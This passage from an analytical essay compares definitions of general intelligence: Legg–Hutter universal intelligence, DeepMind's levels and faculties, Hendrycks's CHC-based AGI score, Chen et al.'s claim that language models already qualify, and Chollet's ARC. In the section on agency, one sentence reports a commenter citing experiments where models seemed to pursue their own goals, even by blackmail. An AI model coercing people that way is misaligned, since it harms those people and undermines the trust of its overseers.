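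These answers make the theory hard to test. When a person fails to learn something, Deutsch can blame the person's software or motivation, and when an animal succeeds, he can credit its genes. It would help if he said how much patient teaching would have to fail with a willing adult before he changed his mind.

The main objection, raised by commenters in the forum discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, is that a truly universal machine has infinite memory and accepts any program, whereas people have limited memory and can't wipe their brains and start again. If a theory is too big for a person to hold in mind, the limit on memory also limits which theories that person can understand. One commenter adds that carrying out a computation isn't the same as understanding it. He says that with an endless notebook he could probably work out a gigantic number by following rules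 and still have nothing to say about the result, and that as a small child he could have learned to manipulate the symbols of advanced physics without knowing why.

Deutsch answers this kind of worry by counting tools as part of a person's ability to understand, and he quotes Einstein's remark that "My pencil and I are more clever than I." The commenter replies that the understanding then belongs to the person and the pencil together. He accepts that a slowly augmented version of himself might come to understand anything, but says this future self couldn't explain it all to his present self.

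I find the commenter's point persuasive, and Deutsch's own remarks strengthen it.

Deutsch guesses that an ape could run a fully human mind if someone made intricate enough changes to its neurons. If the potential for such an upgrade made a mind universal, apes would already be universal explainers. His claim that people are universal explainers must therefore depend on the software they have now, and he offers no proof of that claim comparable to the mathematics of Turing machines.

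Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, argues more modestly that whether one mind can understand the general nature of another depends mainly on whether it can understand abstractly at all and how much it knows about minds. Goldfish don't understand people because they seem unable to understand anything abstractly. People can, so they can understand much about minds far more able than their own. Vinding's view keeps Deutsch's idea of a threshold but not his claim that a mind past it can understand anything.

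### Chimpanzees and the Moon

Yudkowsky's argument for a single capacity starts from evolution. In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017), he describes a chimpanzee as a smaller brain running the previous generation of software. Natural selection never favored people for their skill at algebra, shipbuilding or space flight, yet people do all three and chimpanzees do none. If each field needed its own mental equipment, one species acquiring all of it would be a remarkable coincidence. A simpler explanation is that a fairly modest change improved something every field draws on.

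Yudkowsky's favourite example is the Moon. People can work there and an octopus can't, because the problem that human brains solve is broad enough to cover places without air. He doesn't claim that people are absolutely general. The Moon resembles the Earth in one deep respect, which is that past experience is a guide to the future. He says people would stop functioning in a universe where each measurement of an electron's charge was unrelated to the last.

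The psychologist David Premack drew an even sharper contrast between humans and animals. Science Friday's *Are Humans Smarter Than Chimps?* quotes him as saying that human abilities are all "domain general", while animals have very few abilities, each restricted to a single goal or activity. The article objects that this treats all other species alike, as if there were no point in distinguishing a chimpanzee from a beetle.

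A more serious weakness in Yudkowsky's argument is that people differ from chimpanzees in many ways besides brain size, including language and a much greater talent for copying one another. Anatomically modern humans had existed for some 300,000 years before anyone built a rocket, and the rocket engineers relied on what thousands of earlier people had written down. Culture may therefore explain much of what looks like the effect of a better brain. Chollet had made a similar point about children who grow up without human contact and never develop normal human abilities. Yudkowsky answered that the visual part of the brain also needs light to develop properly, because evolution could count on light being there, but this doesn't mean the ability to see is stored in the light.

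That is a good answer to anyone who thinks culture explains everything, but it doesn't show that the brain's contribution is a single capacity, since better memory, language and imitation could have reinforced one another. The long delay before rockets also supports Yudkowsky's view, because it means that brains that evolved among hunter-gatherers could later learn rocketry from books. Some broad ability to learn has to be part of the explanation, even if that ability is made up of several others.

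### A formula for generality

Legg and Hutter wanted their measure to apply equally to people, dogs, robots and computer programs, and they expressed it as a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ∈E</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup>

- π (pi) is the agent, which chooses each action on the basis of everything it has observed so far.
- μ (mu) is one environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. In Majumdar's formula the same letter stood for a whole distribution of tasks.
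- E is the set of all computable environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup> is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, which lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, the *reference machine*.
- 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> is the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.
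- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence, the sum of its weighted scores.

The rewards serve the same purpose as food in animal experiments, where nobody can explain the goal to the subject. The environments are weighted because there are infinitely many, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. An agent that expects 10 after 2, 4, 6, 8 will then do better on average than one that expects 58.

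One of their examples rewards an agent whenever it does the opposite of what it did last time. The best strategy is to alternate, but an agent that doesn't remember its last action can't learn to do that. Agents that remember more, or plan further ahead, do well in more environments and so score higher. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, scores very low because chess has a small weight and Deep Blue can't do anything else. A basic learning program that keeps statistics on which actions led to rewards would score higher.

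Legg and Hutter didn't know how people would score. They expected people to do well in extremely simple environments, but noted that much of the brain processes sensory information and is "quite specialised", so some learning algorithms might not be far behind. LeCun could have quoted that line in his favour, but he would like it much less that the formula ignores efficiency. An agent that looked up every answer in an impossibly large table would score as high as one that worked the answers out, and Legg and Hutter say they "simply do not care" which it does.

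AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment that fits what it has observed, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the action with the greatest expected future reward. No computer can run it, because no program can calculate K for every environment. The computer scientist Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that even AIXI doesn't learn to act as well as possible in every computable environment.

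### What happens when the reference machine changes

The formula gives every agent a single number, as a defender of one general capacity would want, but that number depends on the reference machine. A task that takes one command in one programming language may take a page of code in another. Similarly, an environment with a short description on one reference machine may have a long one on another, so changing the machine changes the weights.

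Suppose there are only two environments. On the first reference machine, the shortest program for environment 1 is 2 bits long and the shortest program for environment 2 is 5 bits long, so their weights are 1/4 and 1/32. Agent A scores 0.9 in environment 1 and 0.1 in environment 2, and agent B does the reverse. A's universal intelligence is 0.9 × 1/4 + 0.1 × 1/32, or about 0.228. B's is 0.1 × 1/4 + 0.9 × 1/32, or about 0.053. On a second reference machine, the program lengths are swapped, and so are the weights.

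| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Score in environment 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Score in environment 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Total with weights 1/4 and 1/32 | 0.228 | 0.053 |
| Total with weights 1/32 and 1/4 | 0.053 | 0.228 |

A is more than four times as intelligent as B on the first machine, and B is more than four times as intelligent as A on the second, although neither agent has changed.

Switching machines can change the weights only by a limited amount. Any universal machine can imitate another by running a translation program, so K changes by no more than the length of that program. In the example, a shift of three bits was enough to reverse the ranking. A 100-bit translation program would allow a weight to change by a factor of about 10<sup>30</sup>. Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that the relative intelligence of agents can change with the reference machine. They expected the effect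 to be minor for highly intelligent agents, provided the machines were simple, and hoped that someone would find a uniquely simple one.

Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed how bad the problem can get in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. They take the AIXI agent built for one reference machine and find its first action. They then define an environment that never rewards an agent that starts with that action and gives the maximum reward to every other agent. This environment is computable, so they can choose weights that give it, say, 99.9% of the total. Under those weights, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while any agent with a different first action scores at least 0.999.

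The same method works in the other direction. For any computable behavior, even doing nothing, one can choose a reference machine that places it arbitrarily close to the top of the scale. Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg–Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

A defender can fairly object that nobody would choose such a machine, and Leike and Hutter themselves call the machines behind their worst cases unnatural. But nobody has managed to define a natural one. The physicist Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another, but the calculation has no stable solution. Another idea is to accept only machines that need a short translator to and from some standard machine, but someone still has to choose the standard.

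Some weighting of environments is unavoidable, because without it most comparisons between agents end in a draw. Hutter had proved that AIXI is *Pareto optimal*, which means that no other agent can do better in one environment without doing worse in another. Leike and Hutter proved that every agent has this property across the computable environments, since for any agent there are environments that reward exactly what it does and punish anything else. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives the example of a self-driving car. Nobody would want to ride in one controlled by AIXI, which would start with no particular knowledge of Earth, even though Google's driving software would do worse than AIXI in environments that have nothing to do with driving.

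### Where the weights could come from

The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, reject Legg and Hutter's reason for favouring simple environments. They know of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler environments are more likely to be real, and they find "simplicity" too vague to settle the question. They are right that Occam's razor doesn't choose a reference machine. But the weights must favour environments early in the list, because weights on an infinite list can add up to a finite total only if they shrink towards zero. Which environments come early remains open, and the choice matters a great deal. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that environments with a complexity of 100 or less almost completely determine an agent's score, although almost all environments are more complex than that.

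Yudkowsky answers that the actual world should supply the weights, and he illustrates this with ways of predicting coin flips. The rule "heads has a 73% chance" is perfect for one particular biased coin and poor for most others. Laplace's rule, which estimates the chance of heads as (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails, learns the bias of any coin. After 150 heads and 75 tails, it gives about two in three. A person can also notice that the flips are repeating the pattern heads, tails, tails, which Laplace's rule cannot detect. Solomonoff induction, the ideal but uncomputable prediction method on which AIXI is based, would find any pattern that a short enough program could produce. Each method handles nearly everything the previous one could and much more. Yudkowsky argues that, in a world with regularities, it would be perverse not to call the later methods more general.

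He is surely right about cases like these, and the choice of reference machine hardly matters, because almost any sensible weights put the four methods in the same order. In this sense, general intelligence is one thing that a system can have more or less of. The order stays the same because each method is good at most of what the previous one is good at. Agents A and B, however, are each better than the other at some things. The same is true of people and the AI systems that Hendrycks's group tested in 2025, which knew a great deal but were very bad at storing new memories. Putting a person and one of those systems on a single scale requires deciding how much weight to give knowledge relative to memory, and most people who try start from what humans do.

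## General intelligence as the range of abilities people have

People are the only example of general intelligence that anyone has been able to study, so most definitions for machines start from what people can do. On this view, a machine has general intelligence if it can match the human range of abilities, whether that range covers a large or a small part of all possible tasks. Calling this "human-level" intelligence would answer LeCun's complaint. It is harder to say which human abilities count, how good a machine has to be at them, and what to conclude when it is very good at some and very bad at others. OpenAI, a group at Google DeepMind and a group led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety have given quite different answers.

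### Economically valuable work

OpenAI's charter, quoted in Scientific American, defines artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems" that do better than people at most economically valuable work. Systems that only match people, or that need constant supervision to outperform them, would not qualify. The word "most" allows for jobs that machines never learn, and the plural "systems" may allow a collection of separate programs, each good at one occupation. If so, a company could satisfy the charter without building any single system that is general.

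In Majumdar's terms, the economy supplies the task distribution. The advantage is that nobody in a laboratory picks the tasks. But wages are an odd guide to abilities. A care worker earns a wage for looking after a stranger, while a man who looks after his mother at home earns nothing, although both need the same patience, memory and judgement. Machines also change prices. Once a program does bookkeeping for almost nothing, few people will earn a living from it, and it is unclear from the charter's wording whether bookkeeping would still count as valuable work.

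Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) keep the economic question separate in *A Definition of AGI*. They point out that a narrow technology such as the iPhone can generate billions of dollars, and they use another term, "Replacement AI", for a system that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people.

### Levels of AGI

In 2023 Morris's group at Google DeepMind proposed a scale for general intelligence instead of a single threshold. They rate a system separately on performance (how well it does a given task compared with people) and generality (the range of tasks on which it reaches a target level of performance). They consider what a system can do, not how it does it. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they hold that physical skills make a system more general but aren't required.

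| Level | Performance required |
|---|---|
| No AI | None |
| Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better |
| Competent | As good as the middle (50th percentile) of skilled adults |
| Expert | 90th percentile |
| Virtuoso | 99th percentile |
| Superhuman | Better than every human |

Each performance level comes in a narrow and a general version. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, is a "Virtuoso Narrow AI", according to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), while the chatbots of about 2024 reached only "Emerging AGI". To count as Competent AGI or above, a system must reach the stated performance on most tasks, so excelling at a few can't make up for failing at most.

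The scheme defines levels of skill much more precisely than the range of tasks they apply to. *Scientific American* notes that Morris's group didn't specify which tasks to use, how many of them separate a narrow system from a general one, or how to measure the human skill levels. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel object that the scheme also makes generality a matter of yes or no, and they propose five degrees of it, based on the number and variety of tasks an agent masters. Their objection seems right. If "most" means more than half, a system that is expert at 49% of tasks counts as narrow, while systems that are expert at 51% and 95% both count as general, with no distinction between them.

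### Ten abilities from the psychology of intelligence

Hendrycks and colleagues require an AGI to at least match a well-educated adult in both the range and the quality of its thinking. They chose which abilities to include using the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, or CHC, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. Over the past century, psychologists have given many kinds of mental test to many people and used a statistical method called factor analysis to find groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. CHC arranges the results in three layers. The bottom layer contains more than 80 narrow abilities, such as remembering which face goes with which name. The middle layer contains broad abilities, such as reasoning about unfamiliar problems, and the top layer is a single general factor.

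One version of the theory lists sixteen broad abilities. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones, including smell, touch and bodily movement, because they wanted to measure the mind and not its sensors or limbs. They reorganised the rest into ten abilities, each worth 10% of an "AGI Score" on which 100% means AGI.

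| Ability | Parts and their weights | Example of a test | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture: 2% each | Top marks in US Advanced Placement exams | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Letters and words 1%; reading, writing and English usage 3% each | At least 4 out of 6 for essays from the GRE, a graduate admissions test | 6% | 10% |
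| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus: 2% each | Over 90% on a standard set of algebra problems | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Induction 4%; deduction and theory of mind 2% each; planning and adaptation 1% each | Raven's matrices, puzzles about the rule behind a set of patterns | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Visual 4%; textual, auditory and cross-modal 2% each | Questions about a film up to three hours long | 2% | 4% |
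| Long-term memory storage | Associative 4%; meaningful and verbatim 3% each | Recalling an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluency 6%; avoiding false memories 4% | Listing uses for a pencil | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Perception 4%; generation 3%; reasoning 2%; scanning 1% | Finding the way through a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech recognition 4%; voice 3%; phonetics, rhythm and musical judgement 1% each | Transcribing a talk; repeating a rhythm | 0% | 6% |
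| Speed | Ten simple tasks, such as reacting to a signal: 1% each | Drawing circles with a mouse | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | | **27%** | **57%** |

Hendrycks and colleagues weight the abilities equally because they don't claim to know which matter most in a machine. In people, skill at on-the-spot reasoning strongly predicts performance on other mental tests, but they give it no extra weight because, they say, the correlation need not hold for AI systems. They also admit that other weights could be reasonable.

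Most of the scoring uses thresholds. For example, a system gets the full 2% for science if it is proficient in any two of physics, chemistry and biology, so one that knows two sciences well gets the same science score as one that knows every science. Thresholds are suitable for measuring how much of the human range a machine covers, but they make the score useless for measuring anything beyond that range.

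The thresholds are also higher than "a well-educated adult" suggests. A top score on an Advanced Placement exam usually means doing as well as the best fifth of students who take it. On Raven's matrices, a system earns full marks only at the 90th percentile or above, so an exactly average person would get half. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that 100% describes someone "highly proficient" across all the tests, not everyone with a degree. Many people would therefore fall short of AGI on this scale, even though it was chosen because people have general intelligence.

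The zero for long-term memory storage means that neither model could reliably learn something on Monday and still know it on Tuesday. Developers partly hide this by giving a model very long texts to work from, such as a whole codebase, or by letting it search for documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they fail when a task builds up weeks of context. Engineers can test whether a particular workaround fails in this way, and a good enough one would surely deserve some of the marks, since people also rely on written records such as diaries.

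### After GPT-5

These results are from October 2025, and newer models have since replaced GPT-5. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, published a year later, still takes its machine scores from the same table. Other researchers have tested later models against human norms, but with different tests, so their figures can't be used to continue the trend from 27% to 57%.

*Evaluating Cognitive Age Alignment in Interactive AI Agents* (2026) reports results for GPT-5.4 on web-based tasks scored like a children's IQ test, where 100 is average for the child's age. Against the norms for seven-year-olds, the reported values work out to about 180 for verbal knowledge and for working memory, 70 for visual and abstract reasoning, and 79 for speed. The overall score comes to about 131, which would place a child in roughly the top 2% and hides a reasoning score that would place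 the same child near the bottom 2%. Against ten-year-olds, the reasoning score falls to about 56. Part of the weakness may lie in how the agent operates a web page rather than in its reasoning.

Google's Gemini models have developed unevenly too. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) compared six generations of them on tests modelled on those given to people. Accuracy generally fell as the questions got harder, except in general knowledge, where the models scored near the maximum throughout.

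Google DeepMind's newer proposal, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, March 2026), drops the single score and divides general intelligence into ten faculties. Morris and Shane Legg are among its co-authors. Eight of the faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

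To use the scheme, researchers would test a system on private tasks it can't have seen in training. They would give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. The resulting profile would show the percentage of these adults that the system beats in each faculty.

Burnell and colleagues illustrate this with three imaginary systems and publish no scores for real ones. They say good tests are still lacking for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition, and they are working with academics to build them. They want to test whole systems, including any built-in search engine, but a system that looks up the date of a battle is not using its memory. At minimum, they require that the people in the comparison get the same tools.

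They describe a system that scores below the human median in at least one faculty as having "significant cognitive weaknesses". At least half of all people fit that description, because half are below the median in any single faculty. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. The faculties are related, so the true figure must be higher, but it is certainly well short of half. A machine that beat the median person in every faculty would therefore have a more even profile than most people. Beating the median in every faculty is a reasonable test for a machine meant to stand in for almost anybody, but a strange test of whether something has the kind of intelligence an ordinary person has.

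### A list or a whole

Hendrycks and colleagues also prefer profiles. They warn that their total score could mislead, since a system that scored 90% overall but zero on long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that they still treat intelligence as a flat checklist, where a system can score nine points for speed while retaining nothing from one session to the next.

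The objection is partly about how to average scores. Suppose a system scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 on three abilities, each measured from 0 to 1. The arithmetic mean, which is the sum of the scores divided by three, is 0.63. The geometric mean, which is the cube root of their product, is 0.43.

| Scores | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| 1.0, 0.9, 0.1 (a strong ability improves) | 0.67 | 0.45 |
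| 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 (the weak ability improves) | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| 0.7, 0.6, 0.6 (a balanced system) | 0.63 | 0.63 |

Combining ability scores with an arithmetic mean implies that intelligence is a list of separate abilities. A gain of 0.1 in any ability raises the overall score equally, and strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another. A geometric mean implies that the abilities depend on each other, so improving the weakest one is usually the quickest way to raise the overall score.

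Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, makes the choice adjustable. For scores s<sub>1</sub> to s<sub>n</sub>, he uses the generalised mean:

AGI<sub>p</sub> = [(s<sub>1</sub><sup>p</sup> + … + s<sub>n</sub><sup>p</sup>) / n]<sup>1/p</sup>

When p is 1, this is the arithmetic mean, and it approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0. At −1 it is the harmonic mean, which gives 0.25 in the example. As p falls without limit, it approaches the lowest score, 0.1. Fourati averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1. On this measure GPT-4 gets 7% and GPT-5 gets 24%, compared with arithmetic means of 27% and 58%. He starts from a figure for GPT-5 that is one point above the published total.

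He argues that the lower figures are more realistic because they are close to the models' scores on two difficult reasoning tests. GPT-5 scored between about 10% and 18% on one, depending on the version, and GPT-4 scored about 6% on the other. This is weak evidence because a percentage score on a test and a percentage of human ability measure different things, and with two models and two different tests, a near match could easily be luck.

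The figures also depend on the treatment of zero scores. A geometric mean multiplies the scores together, so any system with no long-term memory storage should get exactly zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing zeros with 10<sup>−6</sup>, and reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5. With ten abilities, a replacement 10,000 times larger would multiply the mean by about 2.5 and give GPT-5 about 40%, although the replacement would still be at most 1% of full marks.

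A strict geometric mean is worse, because a person blind from birth would presumably score zero for visual processing and therefore zero overall, yet nobody would say that she lacks general intelligence. The arithmetic mean is more sensible in her case, since she loses only the marks for the visual tests. But someone who can't form new memories would likewise lose only the marks for the memory tests, even though being unable to do so would disrupt almost everything else the person tried to do. To treat intelligence as a whole, researchers need to know which abilities depend on which, not just penalize low scores. These dependencies may differ between a brain and a machine with a search engine.

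The weights are as open to choice as the mean. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also takes its abilities from CHC, but gives half the weight to sensorimotor skill and divides the other half among four kinds of reasoning. A perfect reasoner without a body would score 50% on that scale, while a system without a body can score 100% on the scale by Hendrycks and colleagues. As Aguilera Briones observes, CHC specifies the list of abilities but not how to weight them, adapt human tests to machines or combine the scores.

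### The claim that machines already qualify

In their February 2026 *Nature* commentary, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and his colleagues Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, of the University of California San Diego, claim that large language models have already reached the human level. They begin with a common informal definition of a generally intelligent system as one that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They assume that people have general intelligence. They call the view that nobody has it, which LeCun holds, coherent and philosophically interesting, but set it aside as too remote from most discussion of AI.

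They ask for breadth, meaning ability in several fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and for depth, meaning strong performance in those fields. They don't ask for perfection, or for mastery of every field, because no individual person has either. According to Johnson, who described the essay for the university, they sort the evidence into three tiers:

- At the *Turing-test* level, a system can hold an adequate conversation. Other researchers at the same university found in March 2025 that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the real people.
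- At the *expert* level, it wins gold medals in academic olympiads and solves doctoral-level problems in several subjects.
- At the *superhuman* level, it makes revolutionary discoveries. Hardly any people do this, so Chen and colleagues don't require it.

Chen and colleagues conclude that current models have reached the first two tiers, and that we credit other people with general intelligence on much less evidence. We judge whether people understand by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and Chen and colleagues want us to judge machines the same way.

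Chen and colleagues answer most objections by pointing to a person, real or imagined, with the same supposed defect, and Daily Nous quotes several of these answers. In response to the objection that models state falsehoods with confidence, they point out that people have false memories. They grant that models need vastly more data than children do, but argue that a chess master who took ten years to reach that standard plays as well as one who took a single year. To critics who object that models have no body, they reply that Stephen Hawking's physical limits didn't make him less intelligent. Some critics say that models lack a model of the world, but Chen and colleagues think having one only requires the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. They agree that today's models don't form goals of their own or act unprompted, but compare them to the Oracle of Delphi,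 which could give accurate answers without ever starting a conversation.

### Agency, transfer and what lies behind the answers

The Delphi reply did not satisfy Will Conner, one of the first to comment on Daily Nous. He suggested that a generally intelligent system must be able to transfer knowledge between domains, form new goals when something unexpected happens, and pursue those goals adaptively. In his view, the oracle example merely asserts that these abilities are unnecessary. Another commenter mentioned experiments in which models seemed to pursue goals of their own, even by blackmail, and a third replied that the models were only playing the parts the experimenters had given them.

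The definitions differ on agency. OpenAI's charter requires it, while Hendrycks and colleagues test planning but not whether a system sets its own goals. Under their definition, Conner's point about goals would not be an objection. The point about transfer is harder to answer. Breadth is not evidence of transfer, since developers can train a model on law and chemistry and get good answers in both even if nothing it learned in one helped with the other. Olympiad medals don't settle whether transfer occurs, because there is so much olympiad material to train on. A better test would use a subject that is almost absent from the training data.

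Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus focus on the same worry about transfer in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the long version of a response they published in *Nature*. They say Chen and colleagues have weakened the meaning of AGI, which used to require flexible competence and transfer to unfamiliar situations, not success on fixed tests.

The history partly supports the essay's use of the term. Mark Gubrud's 1997 definition covered systems usable in nearly any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence, which is close to the modern idea of matching people. Burnell and colleagues also quote a definition from *Artificial General Intelligence*, the book Goertzel co-edited, that requires "autonomous self-control" and the ability to learn to solve problems unknown when the system was built. But a definition with a long history can still be a bad one, so this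 only shows that the essay should state which meaning it uses.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues make a stronger point, that similar behaviour can come from different processes. In the 1960s, psychologists trained pigeons to pick out photographs with people in them, including photographs they had never seen. Nobody concluded that pigeons had a flexible grasp of what a person is. Similarly, when people and language models rated the reliability of news sources, they often reached the same verdict by different criteria, which the verdicts alone would not have shown. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to hold back, while the models still gave confident ratings.

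They also mention evidence that AI has had modest economic effects and that models depend on people to set up and check their work. Some of this is forecast, and all of it dates from early 2026 or before, so newer systems could overturn it. Slow adoption is also weak evidence about ability, because companies take years to reorganise around tools that work.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also on Daily Nous, argues that a sufficiently large look-up table could give the right reply to anything typed on a keyboard, yet only the people who wrote it would be intelligent. When we judge that a stranger is intelligent, part of our evidence is that we know a human brain produced the answers. We don't have that evidence about a chatbot, so it isn't prejudice to ask for more. He compares this to shopping for fruit. A quick glance is enough in a normal grocery, but not if you know that someone has been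 making convincing fakes.

Legg and Hutter, by contrast, would rate a look-up table as highly intelligent if it performed well. Maudlin considers this the mistake, and he thinks language models have shown that an unintelligent system can give mostly good answers without being impossibly large. That assumes the models are unintelligent. His argument establishes that the same behaviour is weaker evidence of intelligence when it comes from a machine, but not how much weaker. It would apply most strongly to a model that gave good answers only to questions resembling those in its training data, so the issue is again whether abilities transfer to unfamiliar questions.

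### Whether this only measures likeness to people

Chen and colleagues accuse some of their critics of anthropocentric bias, meaning that they demand human features that a mind doesn't need. Daniel Story, another philosopher, replied on Daily Nous that their own definition is anthropocentric because it makes general intelligence the ability to do what humans do. He says a disembodied alien might be brilliant but would fail their test because it would lack some human abilities.

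Hendrycks and colleagues face the same charge. They acknowledge that their examples are specific to English and don't suit every culture, and they test current affairs and popular music. Gary Lupyan, a cognitive scientist, told *Scientific American* that IQ tests capture the cultural values and conditions of their time. He notes that high-school students now pass calculus, which was out of reach for people a few centuries ago. On Hendrycks and colleagues' 2025 scale, a fifteenth-century scholar would lose marks for calculus as well as popular music. Machines can also do things that aren't on the human list. Burnell and colleagues mention perception by LiDAR, which measures distance with laser light, and expect AI systems to develop more abilities that don't fit their ten faculties.

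The best defence of measuring general intelligence by human abilities is that people can apply the measure, unlike universal intelligence. Anyone can ask a chatbot to recall yesterday's grocery list, and a defender of GPT-5 had no way to argue that its score of zero for memory storage was a pass. The abilities also come from a theory that psychologists developed for other purposes, so AI companies can't rewrite it to suit their latest model. Similarity to people is roughly the right thing to measure for anyone who wants to know whether a machine could do a particular person's job.

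A test score still doesn't mean the same thing for a machine as for a person. Melanie Mitchell warned in *Scientific American* that a machine that does well on a human test may be unable to do the things that a person with the same score could do. Psychologists know what human scores predict because they have followed people who took the tests. Bar examiners don't check whether a candidate can keep an appointment, notice that a client is upset or remember the case next week, because a person who passes the exam can almost certainly do all of these. A machine that passes has to be checked for each ability separately.

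## General intelligence as the ability to learn new tasks quickly

A lawyer who has just passed the bar exam knows nothing about a particular client's business, but can usually learn it in a few weeks. François Chollet thinks tests of intelligence should measure that learning instead of the exam result. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he calls skill "merely the output of the process of intelligence". He objects to judging a system by its skill because its makers can write the necessary knowledge into it or give it unlimited practice. With enough of either, he says, a system can become very good at any number of tasks and still have almost no ability to handle new ones.

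### Chollet's definition

Chollet defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it gains skill over a range of tasks, allowing for what it already knew, how much practice it had and how far the tasks differ from that practice. With some details left out, his formula is:

I = average over T of [S<sub>T</sub> × D<sub>T</sub> / (P<sub>T</sub> + E<sub>T</sub>)]

- T is a task from the *scope*, the range of tasks on which someone compares systems.
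- S<sub>T</sub> is the skill the system reaches on that task.
- D<sub>T</sub> is the *generalisation difficulty*, or how much of the solution the system has to work out beyond what its practice shows it.
- P<sub>T</sub> stands for *priors*, the useful knowledge the system had before it started.
- E<sub>T</sub> is *experience*, the useful information it receives while learning.

Suppose two programs start with no knowledge of chess and reach the same chess rating, one after a hundred games and the other after a hundred million. If the number of games is a fair measure of experience, the formula rates the first program a million times higher on this task. But if the first program's developers had secretly given it chess knowledge worth ten million games, its total for priors and experience would be just over ten million, and its advantage would shrink to about ten times. Chollet's full formula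 counts useful information instead of games, so a game that provided no new information would add nothing, and the real gap would be smaller in both cases.

Goldfeder and colleagues ask whether Magnus Carlsen, whom many people consider the best chess player in history, is "actually any good at chess", and say no, because ordinary computers beat him easily. Measuring skill gained per game gives a different answer. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing tens of millions of games against itself, more than anyone could play in a lifetime, so Carlsen does far better than AlphaZero by this measure. Goldfeder and colleagues could answer that he will never reach AlphaZero's level however long he plays. Both points are correct, because how fast a player learns is different from how good that player can become.

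The formula also gives a low score to the look-up table that Legg and Hutter were willing to call intelligent. The table contains every answer from the start, so its priors are enormous and it never has to generalise.

In the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a speaker accepts efficient learning as one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the whole "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to it. An experienced judge, for instance, may learn new things slowly and still make excellent decisions. She would score below a quick student on Chollet's formula, which, in Gopnik's terms, favours exploring over exploiting.

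A second doubt is whether learning quickly makes a system general. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) adopts Chollet's definition and infers that a more intelligent system is also more general, because it can acquire a wider range of skills. Generality does seem to be a matter of degree, but the inference needs another premise, since a program might learn any board game in five minutes and never learn to hold a conversation. Chollet avoids the problem by defining intelligence relative to a range of tasks. For general AI he chooses the range of human tasks, and he wants a machine to start with roughly the knowledge that people start with.

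### How the ARC puzzles work

Chollet published a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), alongside his definition. A typical puzzle shows three pairs of small coloured grids. The second grid in each pair might be a copy of the first with every enclosed area filled in yellow. The solver then sees a new grid and has to draw the one that completes the pair.

The puzzles are designed to hold the formula's denominator, priors and experience, constant. They need only what Chollet calls core knowledge, such as the ideas of an object, a number and a shape, so knowing a lot of history or law doesn't help. Each puzzle has its own rule and only a few examples, so every solver gets the same small amount of experience. The organisers keep the test puzzles secret so that nobody can practise on them. If priors and experience are the same for everyone, the share of puzzles a system solves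 should reflect how well it learns.

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs the tests and an annual competition, has since released two more versions. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, kept the grids but used puzzles that combine several rules or apply a rule differently depending on context. Its designers also removed puzzles that a program could solve by trying huge numbers of possible rules.

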